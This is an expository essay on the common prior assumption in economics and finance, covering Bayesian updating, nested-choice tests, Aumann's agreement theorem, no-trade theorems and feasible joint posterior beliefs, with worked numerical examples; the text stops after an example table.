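# What the common prior assumption predicts: shared information, correlated choices and their tests in finance and information design

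## Common priors, public signals and why choices move together

Much of game theory, information economics and finance relies on the common prior assumption, which holds that people start from the same probabilities and disagree only because they receive different information. Under this assumption, two analysts who put different odds on a drug's approval would give the same odds if they had read the same things. The assumption is also called the Harsanyi doctrine, after the economist John Harsanyi, who brought it into game theory in 1967 and 1968. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* presents it as one rigorous answer to the old philosophical puzzle of how reasonable and honest people end up disagreeing.

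Data can contradict the predictions of the common prior assumption. If everyone's beliefs come from a single prior distribution, then one person's beliefs limit what others can believe, and therefore which bets they will accept, which trades they will make and how a speaker can persuade them. But any test of these predictions also relies on assumptions about what people saw, how they interpreted it and what they stood to gain. If the test fails, one of those assumptions may be wrong instead of the common prior.

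### Where the assumption came from

Game theory in the 1960s dealt almost entirely with games whose rules every player knew, but real competitors seldom know that much. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) considers two firms competing on price, neither sure of the other's costs. The price a firm sets depends on what it expects the rival's costs to be, on what it thinks the rival expects the firm's costs to be, on what it thinks the rival thinks it expects, and so on without end. The technical problem was that modelling this directly would require an infinite sequence of probability distributions over probability distributions.

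Harsanyi replaced the regress with a fictional lottery. Before play starts, chance draws each firm's costs, and how much each firm knows about the other, from one joint distribution that both firms know. Each firm sees its own draw and uses it to update its beliefs about the rival's. Every layer of expectations then follows from the one distribution, and an analyst can study the game with ordinary methods. This works only if the players' beliefs can all be derived by updating one distribution on each player's private information. Harsanyi called such beliefs consistent, and he did not claim that beliefs always are. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, extended the theory to inconsistent beliefs, but argued that an analyst should use a consistent model unless there are special reasons not to.

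Convenience is only part of why the common prior remained the default. Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, observe that models with different priors put almost no restrictions on how one agent's beliefs relate to another's. A theorist who can give each person any prior can explain almost any disagreement, and so predicts very little. But *Data as Commodity* (2025), which models a data market and has to drop the common prior, points out that the assumption requires all differences in belief to come from information rather than from different models of the world. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, found it odd that economists let tastes vary freely but were reluctant to let probabilities vary, since Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty derives both utilities and probabilities from the individual's own preferences. Theorists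 also disagree over whether rationality requires a common prior (Hanson 2006).

### States, signals and posteriors

Take a company with one drug in trials. The *state* is the fact that matters and that nobody yet knows, here whether the drug works. An investor's *prior* is the probability she gives to each state before new information arrives. A *signal* is anything she may observe whose chances depend on the state, such as a trial result, and the *likelihood* is the probability of that signal in each state. Her *posterior* is her probability after seeing the signal. If her prior that the drug works is p and she sees signal s, Bayes' rule gives

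posterior = p × Pr(s | works) / [p × Pr(s | works) + (1 − p) × Pr(s | fails)].

A *public signal* is one that everyone sees and knows that everyone sees; a newswire announcement comes close. A *private signal* reaches only one person. The *information structure* gives the probability of every combination of signals in each state, so it also determines how closely different people's signals are related. In its full form, a common prior is a single distribution over both states and signals that everyone shares. Awaya and Krishna (2025) point out in *Commonality of information and commonality of beliefs* that agents who share a prior and see only public signals hold identical beliefs, and that each knows what the others believe.

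The posterior, averaged over the signals that might arrive, equals the prior. Multiplying the posterior after s by the total probability of s cancels the denominator and leaves p × Pr(s | works). Adding this up over all signals gives p, since the probabilities of the signals in a given state sum to one. This is the *martingale condition*. Intuitively, an investor who expects to be more confident tomorrow ought to be more confident today. The literature on persuasion, which studies how a sender chooses what an audience will learn, calls the condition Bayes plausibility, as *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (2026) does. Conversely, any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior comes from some signal, by a lemma of Aumann and Maschler on which *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) relies. A modeller can therefore pick the posteriors first and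 find the signal afterwards.

### Four separate assumptions

When economists say "common prior", they are often also assuming that people see the same signals and interpret them the same way. Suppose two investors read the same trial report and come away with different beliefs. One of them may have trusted the company's laboratory from the start, which is a difference in priors. They may disagree about how often a trial of that size gives a good result for a useless drug, which is a difference in likelihoods. Or one may have talked to a doctor who worked on the trial, so their signals differed.

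Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, distinguish agreement on the prior from agreement on the likelihood. Their players openly disagree about the state but face a "commonly understood experiment", meaning that if they knew the state, they would agree on the probability of every result. Much theory takes agreement on the likelihood for granted. Kamenica (2019), surveying the work on persuasion, describes its decision makers as understanding how information is generated.

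The fourth assumption is that the prior is correct on average, meaning that it matches how often the states occur. If both investors give every new drug an even chance of success when one in ten succeeds, they share a prior that is wrong. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, describe a benchmark receiver who "knows the correct prior distribution and thus shares a common prior" with the sender. That inference is sound if the sender also knows the correct distribution, but sharing a prior does not imply that it is correct. Alonso and Câmara do not specify the true distribution, and they do not need to, because they study only what a sender would choose. Anyone who compares beliefs with observed frequencies has to take a position on what the true distribution is.

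### Three investors and one announcement

Ana, Ben and Carla each consider buying a share that will be worth 100 if the drug works and nothing if it fails. After taxes and whatever else they would give up, the share costs Ana 30, Ben 60 and Carla 90. Each wants the best expected return, so Ana buys when her belief exceeds 0.3, Ben when his exceeds 0.6 and Carla when hers exceeds 0.9. All three start from a prior of 1/2 and agree on the likelihoods of the company's next announcement:

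| Announcement | Probability if the drug works | Probability if it fails | Overall probability | Posterior | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1/4 | 0.2 | nobody |
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.5 | Ana |
| Good | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1/4 | 0.8 | Ana and Ben |

The posteriors average to the prior of 1/2, as Bayes' rule requires. Ana buys three times in four, Ben once in four and Carla never. Ben never buys without Ana, so the sets of buyers are nested. This would hold for any announcement, because all three share the same belief, and a belief above Ben's threshold of 0.6 is also above Ana's 0.3.

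Deb and Renou (2021), in *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning*, turn the observation into a test. Their researcher sees who chose what on several occasions, but not the prior, the signals or anyone's preferences. A cycle occurs when one person acts and another does not on one occasion, and the two swap places on another. With two possible states, two actions, and agents who all prefer the action that matches the state, a shared belief can explain the data if and only if there is no cycle.

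Cycles are impossible because a cycle would require the shared belief to be both higher and lower on the second occasion than on the first. Conversely, if there are no cycles, then for any two people, one acts whenever the other does, which ranks everyone from most to least willing to act. We can give them thresholds that rise in that order. For each occasion, we can then choose a signal whose likelihoods move the shared belief above the thresholds of everyone who acted and below the thresholds of everyone who did not.

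Choices by two people on two occasions can therefore refute the model. But the test doesn't show whether people follow Bayes' rule because, as Deb and Renou stress, people who shared a belief and revised it by any method would also produce nested choices.

### Different priors, shared likelihood

Now let the priors differ. Write Bayes' rule once for "works" and once for "fails", divide one by the other, and take logarithms. With the odds of a probability q defined as q/(1 − q), the result is

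log posterior odds = log prior odds + log [Pr(s | works) / Pr(s | fails)].

The last term contains only the likelihoods, so a public signal whose likelihoods all investors agree on moves everyone's log-odds by the same amount and leaves the gap between any two investors' log-odds unchanged.

Suppose Ana's prior is 0.5, Ben's is 0.3 and Carla's is 0.7. The good announcement is four times as likely if the drug works as if it fails, so it multiplies everyone's odds by four. This raises Ana to 0.80, Ben to 0.63 and Carla to just over 0.90, and all three buy. The neutral announcement leaves their beliefs unchanged, and only Ana buys. The poor one lowers them to 0.20, 0.10 and 0.37, and nobody buys. The buyers are still nested, meaning that anyone who buys after a worse announcement also buys after a better one.

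Each investor buys when the likelihood ratio of the announcement exceeds her cutoff, which is her threshold odds divided by her prior odds. The cutoffs are 0.43 for Ana, 3.5 for Ben and 3.9 for Carla. Different priors can change the order of the investors' cutoffs, but they cannot create a cycle. If Carla's prior were 0.95, her cutoff would fall to 0.47 and she would buy on neutral news while Ben waited. An observer who sees only the purchases cannot tell whether Carla has an optimistic prior and a high threshold or an average prior and a low threshold. Alonso and Câmara give a general version of this equivalence, in which a sender whose prior differs from the audience's behaves like one who shares the audience's prior but has rescaled utilities.

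Nesting therefore tests whether people share both the signal and the likelihood. If Ben has a friend on the trial staff, he may buy on a day when Ana does not. Deb and Renou show that unrestricted private signals can explain every possible pattern of choices, even among people with identical preferences. Ben could also take an enthusiastic press release as a sign that the company is in trouble, in which case his odds fall as Ana's rise. If everyone agrees on whether news is good or bad but not on how good or bad, Deb and Renou find that a direct swap from one period to the next is still impossible, whatever the priors, as long as the state stays fixed, but slower reversals are possible.

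The usual defence of common priors also relies on the shared likelihood. The gap in log-odds never closes, but enough informative public signals push everyone's odds so close to zero or infinity that their probabilities nearly coincide. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) report in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* that economists most often justify similar priors in this way, by appeal to common experience. They examine the claim in a model where, as Alonso and Câmara note, people also disagree about how informative the evidence is.

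The result that priors do not matter for nesting depends on two conditions. One is that there are only two states. In an example from Alonso and Câmara, a policy's benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2. A politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and a bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. A pilot study reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, the politician's expected benefit rises from 1.1 to 1.5 and the bureaucrat's falls from 1.7 to 1.5. If it is not, the politician's falls to about 1.06 and the bureaucrat's rises to about 1.83. If we add thresholds to the example, so that the politician backs the policy when the expected benefit is above 1.2 and the bureaucrat when it is above 1.6, each backs it exactly when the other does not. A public signal that both interpret in the same way therefore produces a cycle. With the same prior, they would have had the same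 expectation after either result. So when there are more than two states and people act on an expected value, nesting does test the common prior.

The other condition is that the gap between people's priors stays the same across the occasions compared. An investor who is more hopeful than her neighbour about one drug and less hopeful about another can easily produce a cycle. In Deb and Renou's illustration, two employers see the same applications from three men and three women. Employer 1 invites two men and one woman, and Employer 2 invites one man and two women. There is a cycle over all six applicants, since one man gets an invitation only from Employer 1 and one woman only from Employer 2. Within each sex the choices are nested, but in opposite directions. Deb and Renou read this as suggestive evidence of taste-based discrimination, with thresholds that depend on the applicant's sex.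 By the log-odds formula, the same invitations would come from employers with constant thresholds whose priors about men and women differ.

### What known payoffs add

The common prior assumption makes a stronger prediction when an observer knows each buyer's threshold. With two states and a public signal that everyone interprets the same way, buyers with lower thresholds must buy whenever those with higher thresholds do. If Carla has a higher threshold than Ben but buys on neutral news while he waits, that is evidence that their priors differ.

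There is also a limit on how often anyone can act. Suppose a person's prior is p and she acts only when her posterior reaches a threshold t above p. Let f be the share of occasions on which she acts. Her posterior is at least t on those occasions and at least zero on the rest, so its average is at least f × t. By the martingale condition the average is p, and therefore

f ≤ p/t.

With a prior of 1/2, Ben buys with probability at most 5/6 and Carla with probability at most 5/9. Carla would reach her maximum if the announcement moved her belief to 0.9 with probability 5/9 and to zero otherwise. Ana's threshold is below the prior, so she has no such limit and would always buy if there were no news.

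The ceiling is a limit on frequencies, so it requires a prior that is correct on average. If drugs of this kind work 95 times in 100 and the announcement reveals the truth, Carla will buy 95 times in 100 even if her prior is 1/2. Even without an outside standard of truth, the average posterior depends on whose probabilities are used as weights. If Ben's prior is 0.3, he expects his posterior to average 0.3. Ana, whose prior is 0.5, thinks good news is more likely than he does and expects his posterior to average 0.33. Alonso and Câmara make the general point that a sender's expectation of the receiver's posterior need not equal the receiver's prior.

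An observer who does not know the prior p can still use the argument, because refusals put an upper limit on it. If a person acts with frequency f and needs a belief of at least t to act, her posterior is at most one when she acts and at most t when she does not, so p can be no higher than f + (1 − f) × t. Suppose Carla needs a belief of 0.9 to buy a drug and Ana needs 0.3, and that over many drugs Carla buys 80% of the time and Ana 10%. Carla's purchases then require a prior of at least 0.72, and Ana's refusals require a prior of at most 0.37. No single prior that is correct on average can produce both, whatever they learned in private. The conflict may disappear if the observer has the thresholds wrong, since the same rates are consistent with a common prior if Ana needs a belief of 0.95 and Carla only 0.1.

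## A bet between two people who share a prior

Private signals can explain any pattern of purchases when an observer sees only who bought, but they explain much less when two people deal directly, because each learns from the other's offer. Suppose Ana and Ben share a prior about the drug, have each heard something in private, and now disagree about how likely it is to succeed. If Ben offers to bet on success, Ana should consider what he has heard, and Ben should consider why she would accept. If both carry this reasoning through, they do not bet.

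### Common knowledge and the agreement theorem

A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people who watch something happen and see each other watching have common knowledge of it.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) defines common knowledge mathematically. Each person's information divides the possible states into cells. When a state occurs, Ana learns which of her cells contains it but cannot tell the states in that cell apart. She knows an event if her whole cell lies inside it. She knows that Ben knows it if every cell of Ben's that overlaps hers also lies inside it. Longer chains of this kind involve the states one can reach from the true state by moving repeatedly between states that share a cell of Ana's or Ben's. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains R, the set of all states reachable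 in this way.

The agreement theorem holds that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event A are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. To prove it, suppose it is common knowledge that Ana's posterior is a. R consists of whole cells of Ana's, and in each such cell C she gives A the probability a, so Pr(A and C) = a × Pr(C). Adding up over the cells gives

Pr(A and R) = a × Pr(R).

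R is also made up of whole cells of Ben's partition. If his posterior is b, adding over these cells in the same way gives Pr(A and R) = b × Pr(R). Because the prior is common, Pr(A and R) and Pr(R) are the same in both equations, so a = b.

Aumann thought the result "mathematically trivial" once the framework was in place. The addition works because common knowledge guarantees that Ana's posterior is a in every cell of R. The common prior allows the last step.

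### Nine states

Take nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Ana's information partition has the cells {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Ben's has the cells {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The event is that the state is 3 or 4, and the true state is 1. Ana learns that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so she gives the event probability 1/3. Ben learns that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he gives the event probability 1/2.

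Each of them already knows the other's posterior. Ana knows that Ben's cell must be 1234. Ben doesn't know whether Ana's cell is 123 or 456, but her posterior is 1/3 in both. However, Ben doesn't know that Ana knows his posterior, because he considers state 4 possible. In that state she would be in 456 and would think that Ben might be in 5678, where his posterior is zero. The two posteriors are therefore not common knowledge, and the theorem does not yet apply.

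Now let them take turns announcing their posteriors honestly, a process that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, studied.

| Step | Speaker | States the speaker thinks possible | Announcement | States that remain possible in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 1 to 6 |
| 2 | Ben | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | Ana | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 1 to 3 |
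| 4 | Ben | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 1 to 3 |

Ana's opening announcement rules out states 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said zero. Ben's reply rules out 5 and 6, where he would have said zero. Ana then repeats 1/3. Ben can then rule out state 4, because in that state Ana would have learned the state from his reply and said 1. His posterior therefore falls to 1/3.

With finitely many states, such an exchange always ends in agreement. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also show that, for any number n, two people can repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n. Two analysts can therefore publish the same conflicting forecasts for any number of months without refuting the common prior. Such examples are rare, since with probability one a single step takes both people to the posterior they would have reached by pooling their information.

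### From agreement to no trade

Suppose Ana and Ben can bet in the nine-state example before anyone has announced anything. A ticket pays 1 if the state is 3 or 4, and the proposed price is 0.40. Ben thinks the ticket is worth 0.50 and wants to buy, while Ana thinks it is worth 0.33 and wants to sell.

Suppose Ana and Ben each now consider what they can learn from the other's willingness to bet. Ben would buy only if his cell were 1234, and Ana already knows that it is. Ana would sell in any of her cells, so Ben learns nothing from her willingness. Both still want to bet after this first round of reasoning, but the second changes Ben's mind. If Ana's cell were 456, she would infer from Ben's wish to buy that the state is 4, and she would refuse to sell a ticket that was certain to pay. Her willingness to sell to a willing buyer therefore rules out state 4. Ben is left with states 1, 2 and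 3, values the ticket at 1/3 and refuses to pay 0.40. Changing the price would not rescue the bet, because Ben refuses to pay more than 1/3 and Ana refuses to accept less.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a general version. Their motivating case is a grain trader who receives a private crop report midway through the growing season and wonders whether to speculate in futures. They assume that traders are risk-averse or risk-neutral, agree on the likelihoods of signals, and have made every mutually beneficial trade in claims on the payoff-relevant states before private information arrives. If it is then common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and that every trader likes it at least as well as not trading, every trader is indifferent to it. If all of them are strictly risk-averse, no trade takes place.

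The proof resembles Aumann's. Suppose it is common knowledge in R that everyone accepts a trade and that someone strictly gains. Before any information arrived, the traders could have signed a contract to make this trade if R occurred and do nothing otherwise. Each trader's expected gain from the contract is an average of her gains over her cells in R, so no trader expects to lose and at least one expects to gain. The contract would therefore have improved on the starting position, which contradicts the assumption that no improvement was possible. The agreement on likelihoods matters because it lets the traders replace a contract that depends on signals with one that depends only on the states that affect payoffs.

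Milgrom and Stokey allow traders to have different priors about the states. Traders with different priors about the harvest would bet on it before the report arrived, and by the theorem the report will not make them trade again. Without that earlier round of betting, ruling out trade requires a common prior. In that case the literal prediction is that nobody makes a purely speculative trade, meaning one whose only motive is to profit from the other side's mistake.

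### The converse

A common prior rules out bets, and the absence of bets also implies a common prior. Morris (2020) presents this converse in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, having first proved it in his 1991 doctoral thesis. A *type* is private information a person might hold, like one of Ana's cells. A *trade* is a set of payments, one to each person for each combination of types and state. It is *feasible* if the payments never add up to more than zero. It is *acceptable* if every type of every person expects to gain at least zero and at least one type of one person expects to gain more than zero. Beliefs fit a common prior if every type's beliefs follow by conditioning from a single distribution over types and states that gives every type positive probability. Morris's theorem is that, with finitely many types and states, no feasible and acceptable trade exists if and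 only if beliefs fit a common prior.

One direction has a short proof. Suppose beliefs fit a common prior and someone proposes an acceptable trade. Weighting each type's expected gain by that type's prior probability and adding over all types and people gives a positive total. This total also equals the expected sum of all the payments, which feasibility keeps at or below zero, so no such trade exists.

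The other direction uses Farkas' lemma, which states that a system of linear inequalities either has a solution or can be combined, using non-negative weights, into a contradiction. Here a solution would be an acceptable trade. If no such trade exists, the lemma gives a weight for the feasibility condition at each combination of types and state. These weights, scaled to add up to one, are the common prior.

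The theorem is about people's beliefs after they receive information, and an observer who sees only those beliefs may be unable to tell that the priors differed. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) gives an example with five states. Player 1 will learn whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}, and player 2 will learn whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5}. Player 1's prior is 1/6 on each of the first three states and 1/4 on each of the last two, while player 2's is 1/5 on each state. Before they learn anything, they would both accept a bet on whether the state is in {4, 5}, because player 1 gives this probability 1/2 and player 2 gives it 2/5. Afterwards, player 1's posteriors are the same as if player 1 had started with player 2's prior, so no trade is acceptable to both.

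The theorem also allows payments to depend on everyone's private information, which real contracts seldom do. Morris shows that if people can bet only on the state and their own information, a weaker kind of consistency is enough to rule out trade. When people can make fewer bets, we can infer less about their beliefs from the absence of betting.

### Why people trade anyway

People do trade, and Morris (2009), in *Trade and Information*, judges the volume on financial markets too large to explain without differences in belief. This counts against the common prior only if the theorem's other assumptions hold. *Events Concerning Knowledge* describes how authors usually respond: they "spoil" the rational-expectations model in some way to get the trade they want to study. Some of the resulting models are easier to test against data than others.

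Hedging explains trade with the least change to the theory. A farmer who sells grain futures and a miller who buys them both reduce their risk, so they have not exhausted the gains from trade and the theorem doesn't apply to them. An observer who knows what each of them grows or mills can predict which side each will take and roughly how much they will trade. The benefit of hedging must also outweigh the risk of dealing with someone better informed. In a model from Morris's lecture, a buyer values an asset at slightly more than its basic value and a seller at slightly less. Suppose each gains 1 from an ordinary sale, but the seller may know that the value has fallen by 10. An uninformed buyer then gains 1 if the seller knows nothing and loses 9 if she does, so he buys only if the chance of an informed seller is at most one in ten. Trade should therefore shrink as informed dealing becomes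 more likely, and an observer can check whether it does. If nobody can observe the hedging needs, however, a modeller can assume whatever needs would produce the observed volume.

Noise traders trade for reasons that the model leaves unexplained, such as a sudden need for cash or a mistaken belief that they know something. They give informed traders someone to profit from, and Morris points out that the most cited models of trading all need some non-informational reason to trade. But nobody observes the amount of noise directly, and enough of it can match any trading volume. In a model with noise traders, volume is therefore not evidence about the common prior, and the test has to use prices instead.

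Different priors are enough to produce trade. If Ana gives the drug a probability of 0.5 and Ben gives it 0.3, she can buy his ticket at 0.4 and both expect to gain. A modeller who can choose any priors can explain almost any trade, but known priors still limit what people can agree to disagree about. In *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, Hellman derives a particular pair of priors from two people's posteriors. If their expectations of some quantity are common knowledge, the difference between them must equal the difference between the quantity's expected values under those two priors. When the priors are the same, the two people's expectations must be equal, as in Aumann's theorem.

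The incentive to lie also limits which disagreements lead to trade. In Morris's lecture, Alice sees a signal about whether the state is high or low, which she and Bob consider equally likely beforehand. She thinks the signal is right three times in four, and he thinks two times in three. Suppose she predicts the state, and Bob pays her $24 if she is right and she pays him $60 if she is wrong. She expects to gain $3 and he expects to gain $4, so both accept. Now suppose their opinions are swapped, so that Alice trusts her signal less than Bob does, and the payments are reversed. Each still expects to gain if Alice reports truthfully, but she earns more by lying, because she gets $60 for a wrong prediction. Bob should see this and decline. So if only Alice sees the signal, their disagreement about its quality leads to trade when she is the more confident of the two, a prediction that an observer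 can check.

Dropping common knowledge weakens the no-trade result the most. Milgrom and Stokey give an example in which two people, each two-thirds sure of winning, accept an even-money bet and still accept it after considering what the other's acceptance reveals. As in the nine-state bet, the trade fails only after a further round of reasoning. An observer would have to know how deep people's reasoning goes to interpret a bet, and no finite amount of questioning would settle whether they share a prior. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, shows that this holds for any finite model in which the priors differ but give positive probability to the same states. For any number N, there is a model with a common prior in which people have the same beliefs as in the original model, the same beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on up to N layers.

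Morris's lecture also covers a less drastic way to relax common knowledge. Suppose that everyone believes something with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does so, and so on. If p is close to one, the no-trade result still holds approximately. So certainty that ends after many levels can explain large trading volumes, but a small amount of doubt at every level does not.

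### No trade with different priors

Galanis (2025), in *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, finds that people with different priors can also fail to trade if somebody's information is good enough. He counts two people as trading when their expected values for a security are common knowledge and different. Such trade is impossible, whatever the priors, if the security is *threshold verifiable*, meaning that somebody would know in one reachable state that its value lies above some threshold, and in another that it lies below. That person's expected value must differ between the two states, so it cannot be common knowledge. The condition is also necessary if the security pays a different amount in every state.

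Galanis gives an example with four states where the condition fails. The security pays 1 in states 1 and 4 and −1 in states 2 and 3. The first agent's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the second's are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Neither agent knows the payoff alone, but pooling their information would always reveal it. The first agent's prior is (1/6, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6) and the second's is (1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 1/3), so the first always expects −1/3 and the second always expects 1/3. These expectations are common knowledge, and the second buys from the first. If both had a prior of 1/4 on each state, they would always expect zero and learn nothing from each other.

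The impossibility result applies only when the exact expected values are common knowledge. Suppose a security is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4, and an insider learns only whether it is worth more than 2.5. This is threshold verifiable. If her prior makes her expect 1.9 after bad news and 3.5 after good news, while an uninformed pessimist expects 1.2, she will buy and the pessimist will sell at 1.5 whatever she has learned, and both know it. Willingness to trade at a given price can therefore be common knowledge, even though Galanis's result rules out trade in his sense. He also shows that the protection can disappear as people talk, because an announcement can rule out the one state that somebody could verify and leave the others disagreeing forever.

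### Does rationality require a common prior?

Aumann's 1976 paper gives Harsanyi's case for the common prior: people who have always received precisely the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann saw that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly. He thought the evidence inconclusive, because those who disagree may suspect each other of systematic biases in processing information. He still defended the assumption in 1998, arguing, in Hanson's summary, that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs, so common knowledge of rationality implies a common prior.

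Morris rejected that step in his 1995 essay because rationality, as economists usually define it, doesn't require people to have the same probabilities, just as it doesn't require them to have the same tastes. The dispute is about whether there is a uniquely rational starting point for someone who has no information. Aumann's position requires one, but the usual axioms don't provide it. Hanson argues instead from the origins of priors, and shows that Bayesians who agree enough about how their priors arose must have the same priors.

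Gul (1998) questioned what the common prior assumption means. He was responding to Aumann's 1987 claim that anyone with a Bayesian view of the world must accept a form of equilibrium. That claim relies on a common prior, and *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* distinguishes two readings of that prior. On the first, people really did hold it at an earlier stage. Gul considers this reading "distinctively non-Bayesian" and the common prior problematic within it. On the second, the model only describes what people believe now, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. There was no prior stage on this reading, so Gul thinks an assumption about it has no meaning. The second reading is more realistic for most markets, since investors never all had the same information.

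Several theorists replied by defining the common prior through present beliefs alone, so the definition doesn't require anyone to have lived through a prior stage. Samet's version, which Hellman recounts, starts by asking Eve what return she expects on IBM stock. Adam then says what he expects her answer to be, Eve says what she expects Adam's answer to be, and so on. A second chain starts with Adam. A common prior exists if and only if, for every quantity they could be asked about, the two chains converge to the same number. In the nine-state example, both chains converge to 2/9, which is the prior probability that the state is 3 or 4.

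But Morris pointed out in a 2009 lecture that defining the common prior through bets can make Milgrom and Stokey's theorem circular. They show that a common prior rules out common knowledge of willingness to trade. If a common prior just means that there can be no such common knowledge, the theorem restates its own assumption. It predicts something more only where people once had the same information, or where there is separate evidence about their beliefs.

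Infinite models make a prior stage harder still to defend. Hellman and Pintér (2026), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, extend Morris's theorem to infinitely many states, but only by replacing the common prior with a more technical condition on how people's beliefs fit together. They show why with two examples about Anne and Ben. The states include an endless sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on. Ben cannot tell 0 from 1, or 2 from 3, and so on. Anne recognises state 0 but cannot tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, and so on. In one example, each considers any two states they can't tell apart equally likely. Suppose Ben pays Anne 1 in every even state and Anne pays Ben 1 in every odd state. Neither ever expects to lose, and Anne is sure to win in state 0, so the bet is acceptable.

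In the other example, Anne sometimes thinks the odd state is twice as likely as the even one. To keep her willing to bet, her winnings must then be twice her losses. This happens repeatedly along the sequence, so the stakes would have to grow without limit, and no acceptable bet with bounded payments exists. Yet Anne and Ben have the same common prior in both examples. Whether they will bet therefore depends on more than the common prior, and Hellman and Pintér propose to speak of consistent beliefs instead.

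## Two forecasters with private evidence

An observer who follows two people over many occasions can learn more than one who watches a single bet, because she can record how often each combination of their beliefs occurs. Suppose Ana and Ben each publish a probability of success for every drug that enters trials. They share a prior but have private sources. The observer sees their forecasts, but not their sources or, for now, whether the drugs work. The frequencies she records form the *joint posterior distribution*, which is *feasible* if some common prior and information structure would produce it.

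### Why averages are not enough

For a single forecaster, the martingale condition is enough, since every distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior comes from some signal. A forecaster is *calibrated* if her posteriors match how often the drugs work, so that, for example, 70% of the drugs she gives a 70% chance of working do work.

Two forecasters must both be calibrated about the same drugs, which is harder than calibrating one. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs (Through Examples)* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2021) starts with a prior of 1/2 and two people who are always certain and always disagree. Half the time Ana says 0 and Ben says 1, and otherwise they swap. Each person's forecasts average 1/2, matching the prior. But if both are calibrated, a drug to which Ben gives probability 1 always works and one to which Ana gives probability 0 never does, so they cannot give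 these forecasts for the same drug.

The agreement theorem already rules out this case. It also rules out milder ones, such as Ana saying 1/5 exactly when Ben says 2/5. But if Ana occasionally says something else when Ben says 2/5, their posteriors may no longer be common knowledge, in which case the theorem places no limit on their disagreement.

### A quantitative agreement theorem

Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020), in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, close this gap. Let A be any set of posteriors that Ana might hold and B any set that Ben might hold. Multiply each posterior in A by the probability that Ana holds it, add up the results, and call the sum a. Define b in the same way for Ben and B. If Ana and Ben share a prior, then

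a − b ≤ Pr(Ana in A, Ben not in B)

b − a ≤ Pr(Ben in B, Ana not in A).

Ana's posterior is the probability that the drug works given what she knows, so a is the probability that the drug works and her posterior is in A. This event has two parts, depending on whether Ben's posterior is in B. The part where it is in B has probability at most b, because b is the probability that the drug works and Ben's posterior is in B. The part where it is not has probability at most Pr(Ana in A, Ben not in B). Adding the two bounds gives the first inequality, and swapping Ana's and Ben's roles gives the second.

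If Ana is in A exactly when Ben is in B, both right-hand sides are zero, so their average posteriors a and b are equal, which is Aumann's result. Otherwise the inequalities limit how far a and b can differ, given how often one event occurs without the other. Suppose Ana says 1/5 and Ben says 2/5 equally often. The second inequality then implies that Ana says something other than 1/5 on at least a fifth of the occasions when Ben says 2/5.

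The statisticians Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera had found an equivalent condition in 1995, while working on how to combine experts' opinions. They wrote it as

Pr(Ana in A, Ben in C) + p ≥ a + c,

where p is the prior, C is any set of Ben's posteriors and c is the sum for C. If C contains everything outside B, then c = p − b, and this becomes the first inequality above. They proved that the condition is also sufficient: if a joint distribution satisfies it for all sets A and C, some information structure produces that distribution.

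We can see why the condition is sufficient by picturing water flowing through pipes. To show that a distribution is feasible, we need to choose how often the drug works for each pair of forecasts so that both forecasters are calibrated. Let water stand for the drugs that work. It flows from a source through one pipe for each of Ana's posteriors, then one for each pair of posteriors, then one for each of Ben's, and into a drain. The pipe for Ana's posterior x can carry x times the probability that she says x, and Ben's pipes work in the same way. The pipe for a pair can carry the probability of that pair. If an amount p gets through, all of Ana's and Ben's pipes are full, so both forecasters are calibrated and the distribution is feasible.

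A cut is a set of pipes whose removal would separate the source from the drain, and the largest possible flow equals the smallest total capacity of any cut. Each choice of A and B gives one cut, and the inequalities require every cut to have a capacity of at least p. Arieli and colleagues mention this proof as an alternative to their own, which uses a 1961 theorem by Kellerer.

With ten possible posteriors each, there are about a million pairs of sets to check, so it is easier to have a computer look for the flow directly. A tempting shortcut is to check only intervals, such as "Ana is above 0.6 and Ben is below 0.5". Arieli and colleagues give an example where this fails:

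| Ana's posterior | Ben's posterior | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 9/40 | 1/2 | 9/20 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 19/40 | 0 | 1/40 |
| 19/40 | 1 | 1/40 |

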